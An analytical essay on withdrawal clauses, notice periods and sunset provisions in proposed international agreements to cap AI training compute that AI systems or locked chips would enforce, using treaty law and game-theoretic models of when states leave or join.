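# Withdrawal rights and sunset clauses in AI-enforced international agreements

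## How states leave treaties, and what an AI enforcer would change

Most treaties let their members leave by giving written notice and waiting some months. A government that can't wait can usually stop complying and accept the consequences, because international law has no police force. States monitor one another and decide among themselves how to respond to a breach. Over the past few years, researchers in AI governance have designed agreements, most of them about limiting AI itself, in which software and specially built chips would do part of that work. An AI enforcer is one or more AI systems that detect breaches of an agreement and prevent or penalize them with little or no human decision in each case. Such a system might make promises between rivals believable, but it might also stop states from leaving, whether by formally withdrawing or by ceasing to comply.

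*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. In the draft, human inspectors do the monitoring, at least at first. Suppose AI systems do it instead, and after some years a member announces that it is leaving because a country outside the coalition is catching up.

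Article XV of the draft allows a member to withdraw with twelve months' notice. During those months it must, under supervision, either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the other members may still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

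Suppose a member state gives notice of withdrawal but keeps the chips covered by the treaty. If people run the enforcement, the state expels the inspectors, and the other governments argue about sanctions. If the chips need a new licence from the other members every month, the state's computing clusters stop before that argument has got very far. If software withholds the licences automatically, the departing government may have nobody to bargain with. Treaty law has established rules for notice of withdrawal, but none written for the chips.

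### The vocabulary of leaving

Withdrawal is one party's lawful departure from a treaty that stays in force for the others. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, continued after the United States withdrew. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that many treaties call this denunciation. Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 (GATT) was terminated when the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization took over its rules.

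When one party withdraws from a two-member treaty, the treaty ends, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did when the United States left in 2002. An AI agreement built around the two leading powers, the United States and China, would have the same weakness even if many smaller states signed it, because the others would have little reason to stay if either power left.

Withdrawal also differs from breach, even when the state's conduct is the same. A state that uses an exit clause announces its plans and opens itself to scrutiny. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that it therefore faces different sanctions, reputational losses and reactions from the other parties than a state that stays in and cheats. An enforcer that reacted only to the number of operations a chip performed would treat the two states alike.

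A state can also temporarily suspend its duties under a treaty without leaving it. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and alleged American non-compliance. Some treaties include an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty for a time while remaining a member. Under Article XIX of the GATT, the classic example, a country may suspend a tariff concession if a surge of imports seriously injures its own producers or threatens to. Escape clauses fit some AI duties better than others, because the effects of a suspension can't always be reversed. Trade returns to roughly what it was after a government lifts an emergency tariff, but a state that trains a model during a suspension still has the model when the duty resumes.

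A sunset clause ends a treaty, or some of its duties, on a set date unless the parties renew it. New START had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend by up to five years. They did so, and the treaty has now expired (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it is withdrawing and the withdrawal taking effect. The state remains bound by the treaty during this time. The notice period is three months in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and was two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The most common lengths are twelve months and six months, according to Helfer. The delay stops a government from quitting and breaking the rule on the same day. It also shortens the departing state's head start, which is the time it has free of the treaty's limits before the others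 can respond in kind.

The two AI proposals that specify a notice period for withdrawal disagree because one protects the state that leaves and the other protects those that stay, and no single period does both. Finke recommends four months so that a member can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that buys enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months because the remaining members need that long to make sure that the leaver cannot build anything dangerous.

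### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

When a treaty's text doesn't settle whether or how a state may leave, lawyers turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 42, a state may leave a treaty only as that treaty provides or as the Convention allows.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw from a treaty, or the parties may end it, either under the treaty's own terms or "at any time by consent of all the parties" after consultation. The consent rule is important for automated enforcement because it lets the members legally dissolve their treaty whenever they all want to, whatever its text provides.

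Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on ending or leaving, as is common among security agreements. A state may not leave such a treaty unless there is evidence that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or a right to withdraw "may be implied by the nature of the treaty". A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Helfer traces that wording to a disagreement between two British jurists who reported to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention. In 1957, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no exit clause should last until all its parties agreed to end it, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963, Humphrey Waldock rejected a general presumption against exit and sorted treaties into lists. Under his lists, states could leave trade treaties, alliances and the charters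 of international organizations, but not boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. The Commission could not agree on the lists, so the drafters referred to "nature" and intention without defining either.

In 1997, North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the omission was deliberate, since a protocol to the Covenant and other human rights treaties of the period did allow withdrawal. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in the country and that the treaty was not temporary in nature. North Korea resumed filing reports in 2000.

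The same reasoning would count against a state that wanted to leave an AI treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. A cap on computing power resembles disarmament much more than trade, and so many arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause that leaving one out would look deliberate. An AI treaty could plausibly omit the clause. Finke recommends including one mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

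Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations the state still has to perform. The state may not invoke a change that its own breach caused, or use the article to leave a boundary treaty. Finke suggests that the article could apply if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

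That seems optimistic. Helfer notes that lawyers construe such claims narrowly, and the requirement that nobody foresaw the change is an obstacle here because anyone negotiating an AI treaty today foresees that outsiders may catch up. The draft by Scher and colleagues has an article on what to do if they do. The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the others of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects, the parties must seek a settlement.

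The United States, the country that matters most here, signed the Convention but never ratified it. The rules therefore bind it only to the extent that they are customary law, and whether Article 56 has become custom is disputed. States have in any case left treaties without a clear right to do so. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and soon returned. Both sides then treated its absence as a pause in participation.

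A withdrawal that breaks the rules has no legal effect, so the state remains a party to the treaty, possibly one in breach. Today, foreign ministries argue over the state's legal status while the state does as it likes. An AI enforcer would have to act on that status. Whether a country's data centres could run next month would then depend on whether its withdrawal notice was valid, or whether the "nature" of the treaty implies a right to leave. Someone would have to build answers to these questions into the system beforehand or have the system refer them to a person.

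### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many security agreements have no exit clause, but drafters of arms control treaties have often avoided the resulting uncertainty by including a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The best-known example is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provides the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and nearly every phrase in the article's first paragraph matters.

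Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". It needs nobody's consent, and no vote takes place.

A party may withdraw from the NPT "if it decides" that the condition for withdrawal holds, so the departing state is the judge. The treaty sets up no court or committee to approve the decision, and Helfer finds the same arrangement in arms control treaties generally. Other parties can dispute a withdrawal politically, as they did when North Korea left the NPT, but the withdrawal article gives them no power to overrule it.

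The state must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have occurred and that they "have jeopardized" its supreme interests. A banking crisis would not count, nor would a general dislike of the treaty. Read strictly, the perfect tense rules out a danger that is only forecast, but this restricts a state little when it judges its own withdrawal.

The state then gives three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, including a statement of the events it cites as its reason for leaving. This statement is the only explanation it has to give, and most treaties don't require even that. Nobody has to accept the explanation, but the other parties can respond to it, and the Council has three months to react.

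The second paragraph of Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely.

Article XV of the draft AI treaty copies the central formula almost word for word, including "if it decides". It lengthens the notice to twelve months, adds a duty to give up the chips and drops the statement of events. An AI enforcer working under this clause could check only that a notice had arrived and that twelve months had passed, because the departing government alone decides whether the events were extraordinary. Drafters who wanted software to examine the reasons would have to abandon this self-judging formula, which has let states sign such treaties without giving anyone else control over their security.

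### Four degrees of AI enforcement

How much of this an AI enforcer would change depends on what it can do without asking anyone.

An AI enforcer might only monitor, checking satellite images, power records and camera feeds and reporting to governments. Published proposals are less automated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, and seven rely on on-site inspectors. A state can defy monitoring today by expelling the inspectors or hiding the facility, and it could still do both under an AI monitor. Hiding might become harder, but detection has physical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and a smaller site looks much like any other building. The main change would be that other governments would learn of a breach sooner and with less doubt, though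 they would still have to decide how to respond.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a stronger form of enforcement, in which a state's own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) obey its instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. Today, a government that wants to break a treaty gives the order to officials and engineers. Some may refuse or leak, but usually enough of them comply. If agents did most of that work and all of them refused, the order would fail.

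The government could get around this by giving the job to people, using agents without the restriction, or retraining the ones it has. It might also be able to use a contractor's agents, since the proposal covers only those that states deploy. How tightly the restricted agents bind a state therefore depends on how much it needs them and on whether the other parties can tell which agents it is running.

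Hardware that stops working without approval makes disobedience physically difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new licence. Scher and colleagues mention licences that several countries would have to approve, and kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. They leave both out of their own draft because, they say, these measures go beyond minimal deterrence. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches and three include licences of this type.

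Export controls are the usual tool, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Chips already in the country keep running after the deal collapses. If the chips were locked to a licence, they would stop, and the departing country would have to break the lock, build its own chips or fall back on older ones that have no lock.

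A state that withdrew lawfully would be in the same position as one that cheated, unless the designers had provided for the difference. It isn't clear how soon any of this could work against a determined government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with its own supervising processor and lists technical problems that engineers would still have to solve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes modules of this kind as conceptual.

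The last degree, which is hypothetical, is a system that imposes penalties itself, for instance by cutting off licences or freezing funds as soon as it detects a breach. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council of governments decides whether a violation has occurred and may then call for sanctions or demand that the violator give up hardware. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so as drafted either could apparently block an inspection of itself.

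States rely on enforcement being uncertain. A government thinking of breaking a treaty today can hope that the other parties will disagree, lose interest or settle for a new deal. It can also decide that the sanctions are worth bearing, as North Korea did. If an AI imposed penalties automatically, a government could still break the treaty if it could bear the penalties, but it could no longer hope to escape them.

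The most extreme form is irrevocable enforcement, which neither one party nor a vote of all the parties can end. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can dissolve a treaty at any time if they all agree. If the system kept penalizing them afterwards, it would be enforcing a treaty that no longer existed.

### Three open questions

No treaty is enforced by AI, and none caps the computing power used to train it. Finke describes efforts towards such a cap as still in very early stages. In September 2026, AI was at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By November, Washington wanted a two-year lead before it talked to Beijing, according to Mahmood's *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026). Evidence about how states would behave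 under an AI enforcer is therefore indirect. It has to come from formal models, treaty statistics, laboratory experiments, the record of past withdrawals and expiries, and the designs and drafts of proposed agreements.

Three questions matter most to a government deciding whether to sign. Can an AI-enforced agreement let members leave without collapsing once one of them does? How should the enforcer treat a state that broke no rule by leaving but may now be dangerous? Would states join if nobody could ever switch the enforcement off?

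## Formal models: can members be free to leave without the agreement unravelling?

An agreement is self-enforcing if every member does better by staying than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties this way in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), since nobody can force states to comply. On this view, a right to withdraw matters less than it seems to, because a government can usually stop complying anyway. An exit clause mostly determines how much warning the other members get.

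### Notice and the head start

Suppose several states have paused AI development and one of them is considering leaving. If it stays, it gets a benefit of *c* per month from lower risk, saved money and anything else it joined for. If it leaves, it gets a larger benefit of *a* per month during its head start, while the others are still holding back. Once they respond by racing too or imposing sanctions, it gets only *d* per month.

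Governments also care more about this year than about the next. The model captures this with a discount factor, δ, a number below 1 that multiplies a benefit once for each month of waiting. Staying for good is then worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). For a head start of h months, leaving pays when

a(1 − δʰ)/(1 − δ) + δʰ·d/(1 − δ) > c/(1 − δ)

The first term covers the head start and the second covers everything after it. The head start h is the time the others need to respond minus the notice period, or zero if the notice period is longer. The payoff during the notice period doesn't affect the comparison, because the state is still complying and receives c whether it is leaving or staying.

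Suppose c = 3, a = 5, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, and the others need 12 months to respond. These numbers are only illustrative. A discount factor of 0.9 a month describes a very impatient government, one that values a benefit a year away at 28% of the same benefit today.

| Notice (months) | Head start (months) | Value of leaving | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 38.7 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 32.8 | 30 |
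| 6 | 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The state leaves if the notice period is shorter than about five and a half months and stays if it is longer. So an agreement can let any member leave at any time and still hold together, provided the notice period covers enough of the time the others need to respond.

The condition simplifies to δʰ < (a − c)/(a − d), so it depends heavily on patience. At δ = 0.99, a state wouldn't benefit from leaving with any head start shorter than 69months, provided the others would punish it for ever. A chapter on environmental treaties published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, derives the same condition for a head start of one period. It then explains that states might not believe the threat, because everyone would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and everyone knows this in advance. In the example with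 six months' notice, a state gains by leaving if it expects the others to take it back on the old terms within about 20 months of their response.

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* describes another drawback of patience. States that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to a deal, but they also have more reason to bargain hard, since they'll live with the terms for longer. This can delay the deal.

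### What an AI enforcer would change

A government can cheat instead of giving notice. It then keeps the full 12 months plus whatever time passes before anyone detects the cheating, so cheating is worth at least 38.7 in the example, more than either staying or leaving lawfully. A notice period therefore deters nobody unless the other members can catch a state that starts early.

An AI enforcer could help by detecting the breach sooner. If it cut the time from breach to response to six months, cheating would be worth 28.7 and staying 30. The treaty would then need no notice period, because even a state that left overnight would gain too little to make leaving worthwhile. In this model, faster enforcement can substitute for longer notice, so a good enforcer could make lawful exit easier. But software can speed up only detection and perhaps the decision about how to respond. If the other states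 have to build data centres, Finke's figure of about four months for the fastest one so far is a better guide to how long the response would take.

A departing state might also use the notice period to prepare in secret, by stockpiling chips or readying a training run. If secret preparation during a six-month notice period adds two months to the state's head start, the head start is back to eight months and the state again benefits from leaving. Continuous monitoring until the last day would prevent this.

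The enforcer could also reduce what a member gains by leaving. If locked chips cut a from 5 to 3.5, leaving would be worth 27.9, less than staying, even with no notice and a 12-month head start. If a fell below c, no head start would be long enough to make leaving worthwhile.

But locks can also slow the states that stay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs, either of which may break an AI agreement and restart the race, and asks which type of agreement would add least to the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement that only verifies what the blocs are doing looks fragile because either can break it suddenly, but the first to defect may gain less from doing so, presumably because the other can restart just as suddenly. An enforcer that holds everyone's chips has to release the remaining members' chips quickly, or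 it will lengthen the defector's head start instead of shortening it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause in AI development needs to deter cheating. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI, but either could secretly start again. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time and an open race follows. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. Monitoring at that level would deter cheating in the model, even though 68% of attempts would succeed. A government worried about its survival would probably want a much better chance of catching the other side.

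"In time" here means before the follower draws level with the frozen leader. This window shrinks during a pause because chips keep accumulating, so a follower that restarts later moves faster. With computing power doubling every six months, Gan calculates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start, 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which in the baseline example costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the dates aren't forecasts, but they illustrate how much cheap automated inspection might help.

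The model is about cheating, but its figures also show how much time notice adds. Suppose the follower announces its withdrawal in month 18 and starts six months later. The leader has 11.7 months before the follower draws level, six of them from the notice period. That is almost as long as it had against a secret breakout on the first day. The same notice given a year later would leave the leader less time. A treaty with a fixed notice period will therefore protect its members less and less while computing power keeps growing.

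### If a short lead lasts for ever

All these calculations assume that the other members can eventually push the leaver's benefit down to d. With AI, they might not be able to. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure its rivals. They discuss the possibility that advanced AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, making it able to get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. They note that a loss that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that has since become far more powerful, and this difficulty applies equally to a state leaving a treaty.

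A state that reached this position during its head start would receive 5 a month permanently, which is worth 50 in the example, against 30 for staying. With six months' notice and a six-month head start, even a 6% chance that the lead becomes permanent is enough to make leaving the better choice. A penalty that arrives after the lead has become decisive won't deter a state from leaving, however certain and automatic it is. The enforcer would have to act earlier, by removing the head start or the leaver's ability to use it.

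A lead of a few months may not be decisive. Patell and Guest themselves say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, partly because the leading state would have to protect itself against retaliation, and they add that a lead might be temporary. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but its progress is then slow because it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. The breakout is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state can use it at once.

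*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is dangerous for the racer. Its payoff table gives each side 5 if neither races, but only 3 to a state that races alone. This makes a smaller than c, so a state never gains by leaving, whatever the notice period. If this is right, an AI agreement needs little enforcement among governments that understand the danger. But the threat of retaliation also becomes harder to believe, because the remaining members have to be willing to race in response, and a race that is bad enough for the leaver may be too bad for them as well. In Gan's baseline the threat is believable because restarting recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 at an extra cost, including risk, of 0.8. It would stop being believable if the risk of catastrophe were somewhat higher.

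The disagreement is about what AI can do, and no treaty clause can resolve it. When a government considers leaving, its beliefs about AI will matter more than the facts. An agreement that is stable among cautious governments could therefore fail if one election brings a less cautious government to power.

### More than two members

When an agreement has many members, a state can leave and still benefit from what the others do. The FAO chapter illustrates this with an example of Barrett's in which ten identical countries can each pay to reduce a shared pollutant. Members of the treaty choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

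| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 |

Only three countries stay. When one of ten leaves, the other nine each cut their own effort from 400 units to 360, because they now take one fewer country's benefit into account. This is the strongest response that is in their interest, and it is far too weak to outweigh what the leaver saves. The three-member treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

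Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows that it is mostly wrong to blame weak enforcement when agreements unravel. He assumes that every state perfectly obeys any treaty it has joined, which is roughly what a flawless AI enforcer would achieve if it had power only over members. In the basic version of his model, perfect compliance doesn't increase the number of states that can sustain full cooperation. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as though it had left. A threat strong enough to keep states from leaving is therefore strong enough to keep them from cheating, and without such a threat they leave lawfully.

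In these models, large treaties survive when they achieve little. The number of states that can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. If cooperating costs a state 4 and gives every state 3, only two states can sustain it. If cooperating costs 149 and gives every state 1, 150 can, but each ends up only 1 better off.

This is a serious objection to the idea that better policing will make a broad AI treaty hold, but two features of the AI case weaken it. First, Barrett assumes that everyone can already see what everyone else is doing, so his result leaves out the main benefit of an AI monitor. Second, few states can build frontier AI. In his model two states can always sustain full cooperation, so a treaty that in practice depends on the United States and China starts from the most favourable case. Cooperation would become harder to sustain as more countries became able to join the race.

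Later work is somewhat more hopeful. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the economics literature, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) report that payments between members, trade restrictions and penalties can all bring more states into a treaty under the right conditions, and that models in which states can join at different times give better results than models with a single take-it-or-leave-it choice.

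The remaining members may also have a better response than cutting their own effort. In Harstad's climate model in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, when a country unexpectedly stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment in green technology, because a country that has invested heavily will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. The prospect of losing that investment keeps countries in. This works only if the treaty doesn't control investment. If it does, the members can make a short agreement work nearly as well as a long one, so the threat disappears and few countries join. Green technology isn't a close match for AI chips, but the result suggests that having an enforcer cover more activities doesn't always make a treaty stronger.

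### One exit after another

The ten-country example covers one departure at a time, but a departure can also change the choice facing those who stay. *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin 2016) compares environmental treaties to languages, which are worth more to each speaker the more people speak them. Each exit lowers the value of staying for everyone else, and the fear of more exits lowers it further, so a few departures can cause the treaty to collapse.

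In the notice model, one state's exit can be enough to make the others leave. With six months' notice, leaving is worth 28.7, so members stay as long as c is at least 2.87. If one state leaves for domestic reasons and this lowers c for the rest from 3 to 2.8, the value of staying falls from 30 to 28, and every remaining member does better by leaving. With nine months' notice, c could fall to about 2.1 before this happened. If negotiators choose the shortest notice period that deters a first exit, and a state leaves anyway, any resulting fall in c will give the others reason to leave too.

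Some treaties unravel more easily than others when members leave. Druzin (2017), in *The Coming Collapse of the Paris Climate Agreement*, considers environmental agreements fragile because they impose costs now for a benefit that depends on nearly everyone taking part. A trade agreement keeps much of its value for the remaining members. An AI pause would probably be more fragile than either if a major power left, because the others would lose the benefit of its restraint and also face a rival racing to build advanced AI. The departure of a country with no advanced chips would change very little.

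Druzin expected the American withdrawal to bring down the Paris Agreement eventually, but it hasn't yet. This is consistent with *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, in which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a single exit doesn't generally endanger an international organization, though departures by a larger share of the members do. Tipping is better understood as something that can happen when members are already close to indifferent between staying and leaving.

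Druzin's remedy is a large deposit that each state pays on joining and forfeits if it breaks its commitments. He designed it for breach, but negotiators could extend it to early withdrawal. In the example with four months' notice, leaving is worth 2.8 more than staying, so a deposit of 3, one month's benefit from the treaty, would be enough to keep the state in. An AI enforcer could hold the deposit and enforce the forfeit automatically. The deposit would not deter a state that expects a permanent lead, for the reason Patell and Guest give.

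### Ending the treaty for everyone

A treaty could also include a clause that ends it for all parties once certain members leave. In the ten-country example, if any exit ended the treaty, a leaving country's payoff would fall from 20,000 to 3,800 instead of rising to 32,600, so all ten would stay.

The difficulty is again whether anyone would believe the threat. After one country left, the other nine could each get 16,600 by carrying on but only 3,800 by letting the treaty end. They would want to carry on, and the leaver would count on that. Programming an enforcer to shut the agreement down wouldn't fully solve this, because the nine could sign a new treaty the next day. The threat would deter leaving only to the extent that starting again was slow and difficult. This can matter. For example, Bellelli and colleagues cite a model in which more countries take part to avoid the delays of renegotiation.

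The termination clause is much more believable if it applies only to the powers whose restraint the treaty depends on. In Gan's example, a country gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival races and 1.0 if it races too, so it would stop holding back even without the clause. The clause would let it do so lawfully on the day the rival's withdrawal took effect, without giving notice or arguing about its obligations. An enforcer could release its chips at the same moment, which would shorten the rival's head start. But one such withdrawal would also free every other member, including some that might have kept to the limits, so the treaty would be certain to collapse when it might otherwise have survived.

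States do accept similar rules when they found a treaty. Many environmental agreements take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) show why countries tempted to free-ride would still agree to such a threshold. In experiments reported by McEvoy in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, a membership requirement worked very well when the best outcome needed every player, but when it needed only some of them, players often deliberately blocked groups that would have been profitable, possibly because they resented the free riders. A termination clause naming only the leading AI powers might cause the same resentment among the smaller states it leaves out, which would have to accept the treaty's limits without any power to end them for others.

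## Formal models: would permanent enforcement keep states from joining?

Rules that stop members from leaving a treaty can also deter other states from joining. A government that could never leave would have to judge, when signing, whether the agreement would still suit it decades later.

### The value of being able to leave

Suppose a state is considering a ten-year AI agreement. With probability 0.8, the state gains 2 a year from it. With probability 0.2, the state loses 10 a year, perhaps because an outsider catches up. The state learns which case it is in after the first year. The numbers are only illustrative, and for now a benefit in year ten counts as much as one in year one.

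If the state must stay for all ten years, it gets 20 in the good case and −100 in the bad one. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so it refuses to sign, although the agreement would probably have benefited it. If it can leave with one year's notice, then in the bad case it announces its withdrawal at the end of year one, leaves at the end of year two, and loses only 20. Its expected payoff is then 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, so it signs. The right to leave raises its expected payoff from signing by 16, even though there is an 80 percent chance that it would never use that right.

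| Notice (years) | Years of loss in the bad case | Expected value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 (no exit) | 10 | −4 |

The state loses 2 for each extra year of notice and breaks even at seven years. In the notice-period model, members needed at least five and a half months' notice to deter a first exit, so on these figures negotiators could choose any period between five and a half months and seven years. If the bad case is worse and the state loses 50 a year in it, the state accepts at most about seven months. A government that fears losing a race for advanced AI might expect losses that large, and would then refuse the twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

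Permanence doesn't deter every state. With the original payoffs, a state that puts the chance of the bad case below one in six will sign with no right to leave. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, derives that states will choose fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain or more risk-averse, and less often when such terms are burdensome. In the example, a government that counts every loss double will accept three years' notice instead of seven.

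Real governments don't learn everything after one year. *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) models federations and currency unions in which each member's benefit drifts up and down at random, so a member may sit through some bad years in the hope that things improve. Against scholars who wanted constitutions to forbid secession, Huysmans and Crombez argue that a suitably burdensome exit clause doesn't make departures more likely, because a member could otherwise break away by force. That argument would fail if an AI enforcer were strong enough to prevent a forced exit. The clause would then be the only way out, so including it would make departures more likely.

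### Paying to escape, and signing for a trial period

Leaving an agreement is a drastic response to a temporary problem. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study a milder one, an escape clause with a penalty for using it. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low, but each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own firms. In any period, a government can comply, raise tariffs and accept the penalty, or raise tariffs without accepting it. If it does the last of these, the other country never cooperates again.

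An invented example shows how a penalty for using an escape clause works. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 a year more to each country than no agreement, and each has a discount factor of 0.8 a year, so a country that loses the agreement for good loses 4. In a normal year a government would gain 1 by raising tariffs, so it complies. In a crisis it would gain 12, which is more than 4, so without an escape clause it breaks the agreement. If an escape clause lets it raise tariffs for a penalty of 2, it accepts the penalty during the crisis and returns to the agreement the next year.

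The agreement survives only if the penalty is between 1 and a little under 4. With a penalty of 0.5, the government would escape every year, and with a penalty of 5, it would quit rather than accept the penalty. The upper limit is a little under 4 because each country must also put up with the other's escapes.

The country pays because it wants to stay in, so the institution only has to check the payment and inform the others. A system that only monitors could do this. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about bargaining between AI systems, suggests that the parties might more readily accept an overseer that only verifies than one that punishes.

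Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause. An AI treaty could hardly sell temporary exemptions from a training cap, but it could perhaps sell exemptions from duties that a state can catch up on later, such as filing reports by a deadline.

A treaty can also start with a trial period. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. They can sign nothing, sign a permanent agreement, or sign a limited-term agreement and negotiate a permanent one after learning how it works. The less certain they are about the division, the more attractive the trial becomes. Renegotiation takes time and money, so states don't always choose a trial.

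In the ten-year example, a two-year trial followed by renewal is worth 12, the same as a right to leave with one year's notice. But everyone's commitment lapses at the end of a trial, so the others might not renew an agreement that suits the state. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, the trial is worth only 8.8.

Koremenos adds that trials are less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. This looks like a serious problem for AI treaties, because five years of restraint without a disaster could mean either that the treaty prevented one or that there was no danger. Members would know more about what they had given up than about what they had gained, so they might end a treaty that was working.

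Koremenos's case study is the NPT. According to an excerpt from *Networked Nonproliferation*, American officials expected in 1967 that non-nuclear states would object to a treaty of unlimited duration. The parties did not make the treaty permanent until 1995.

### Harder bargaining over longer deals

Even states that are willing to join a permanent agreement may take longer to settle its terms. James Fearon's model in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Once one does, they have to keep each other to the deal. When there is any delay, the average wait for agreement is

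(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which governments discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and r is 10%, which gives an average wait of one year. By the same formula, the wait is two years at a rate of 5% and ten years at 1%. A patient state holds out longer because it has more to gain from better terms and minds waiting less. By the same logic, states agree faster when the gains from cooperation run out sooner.

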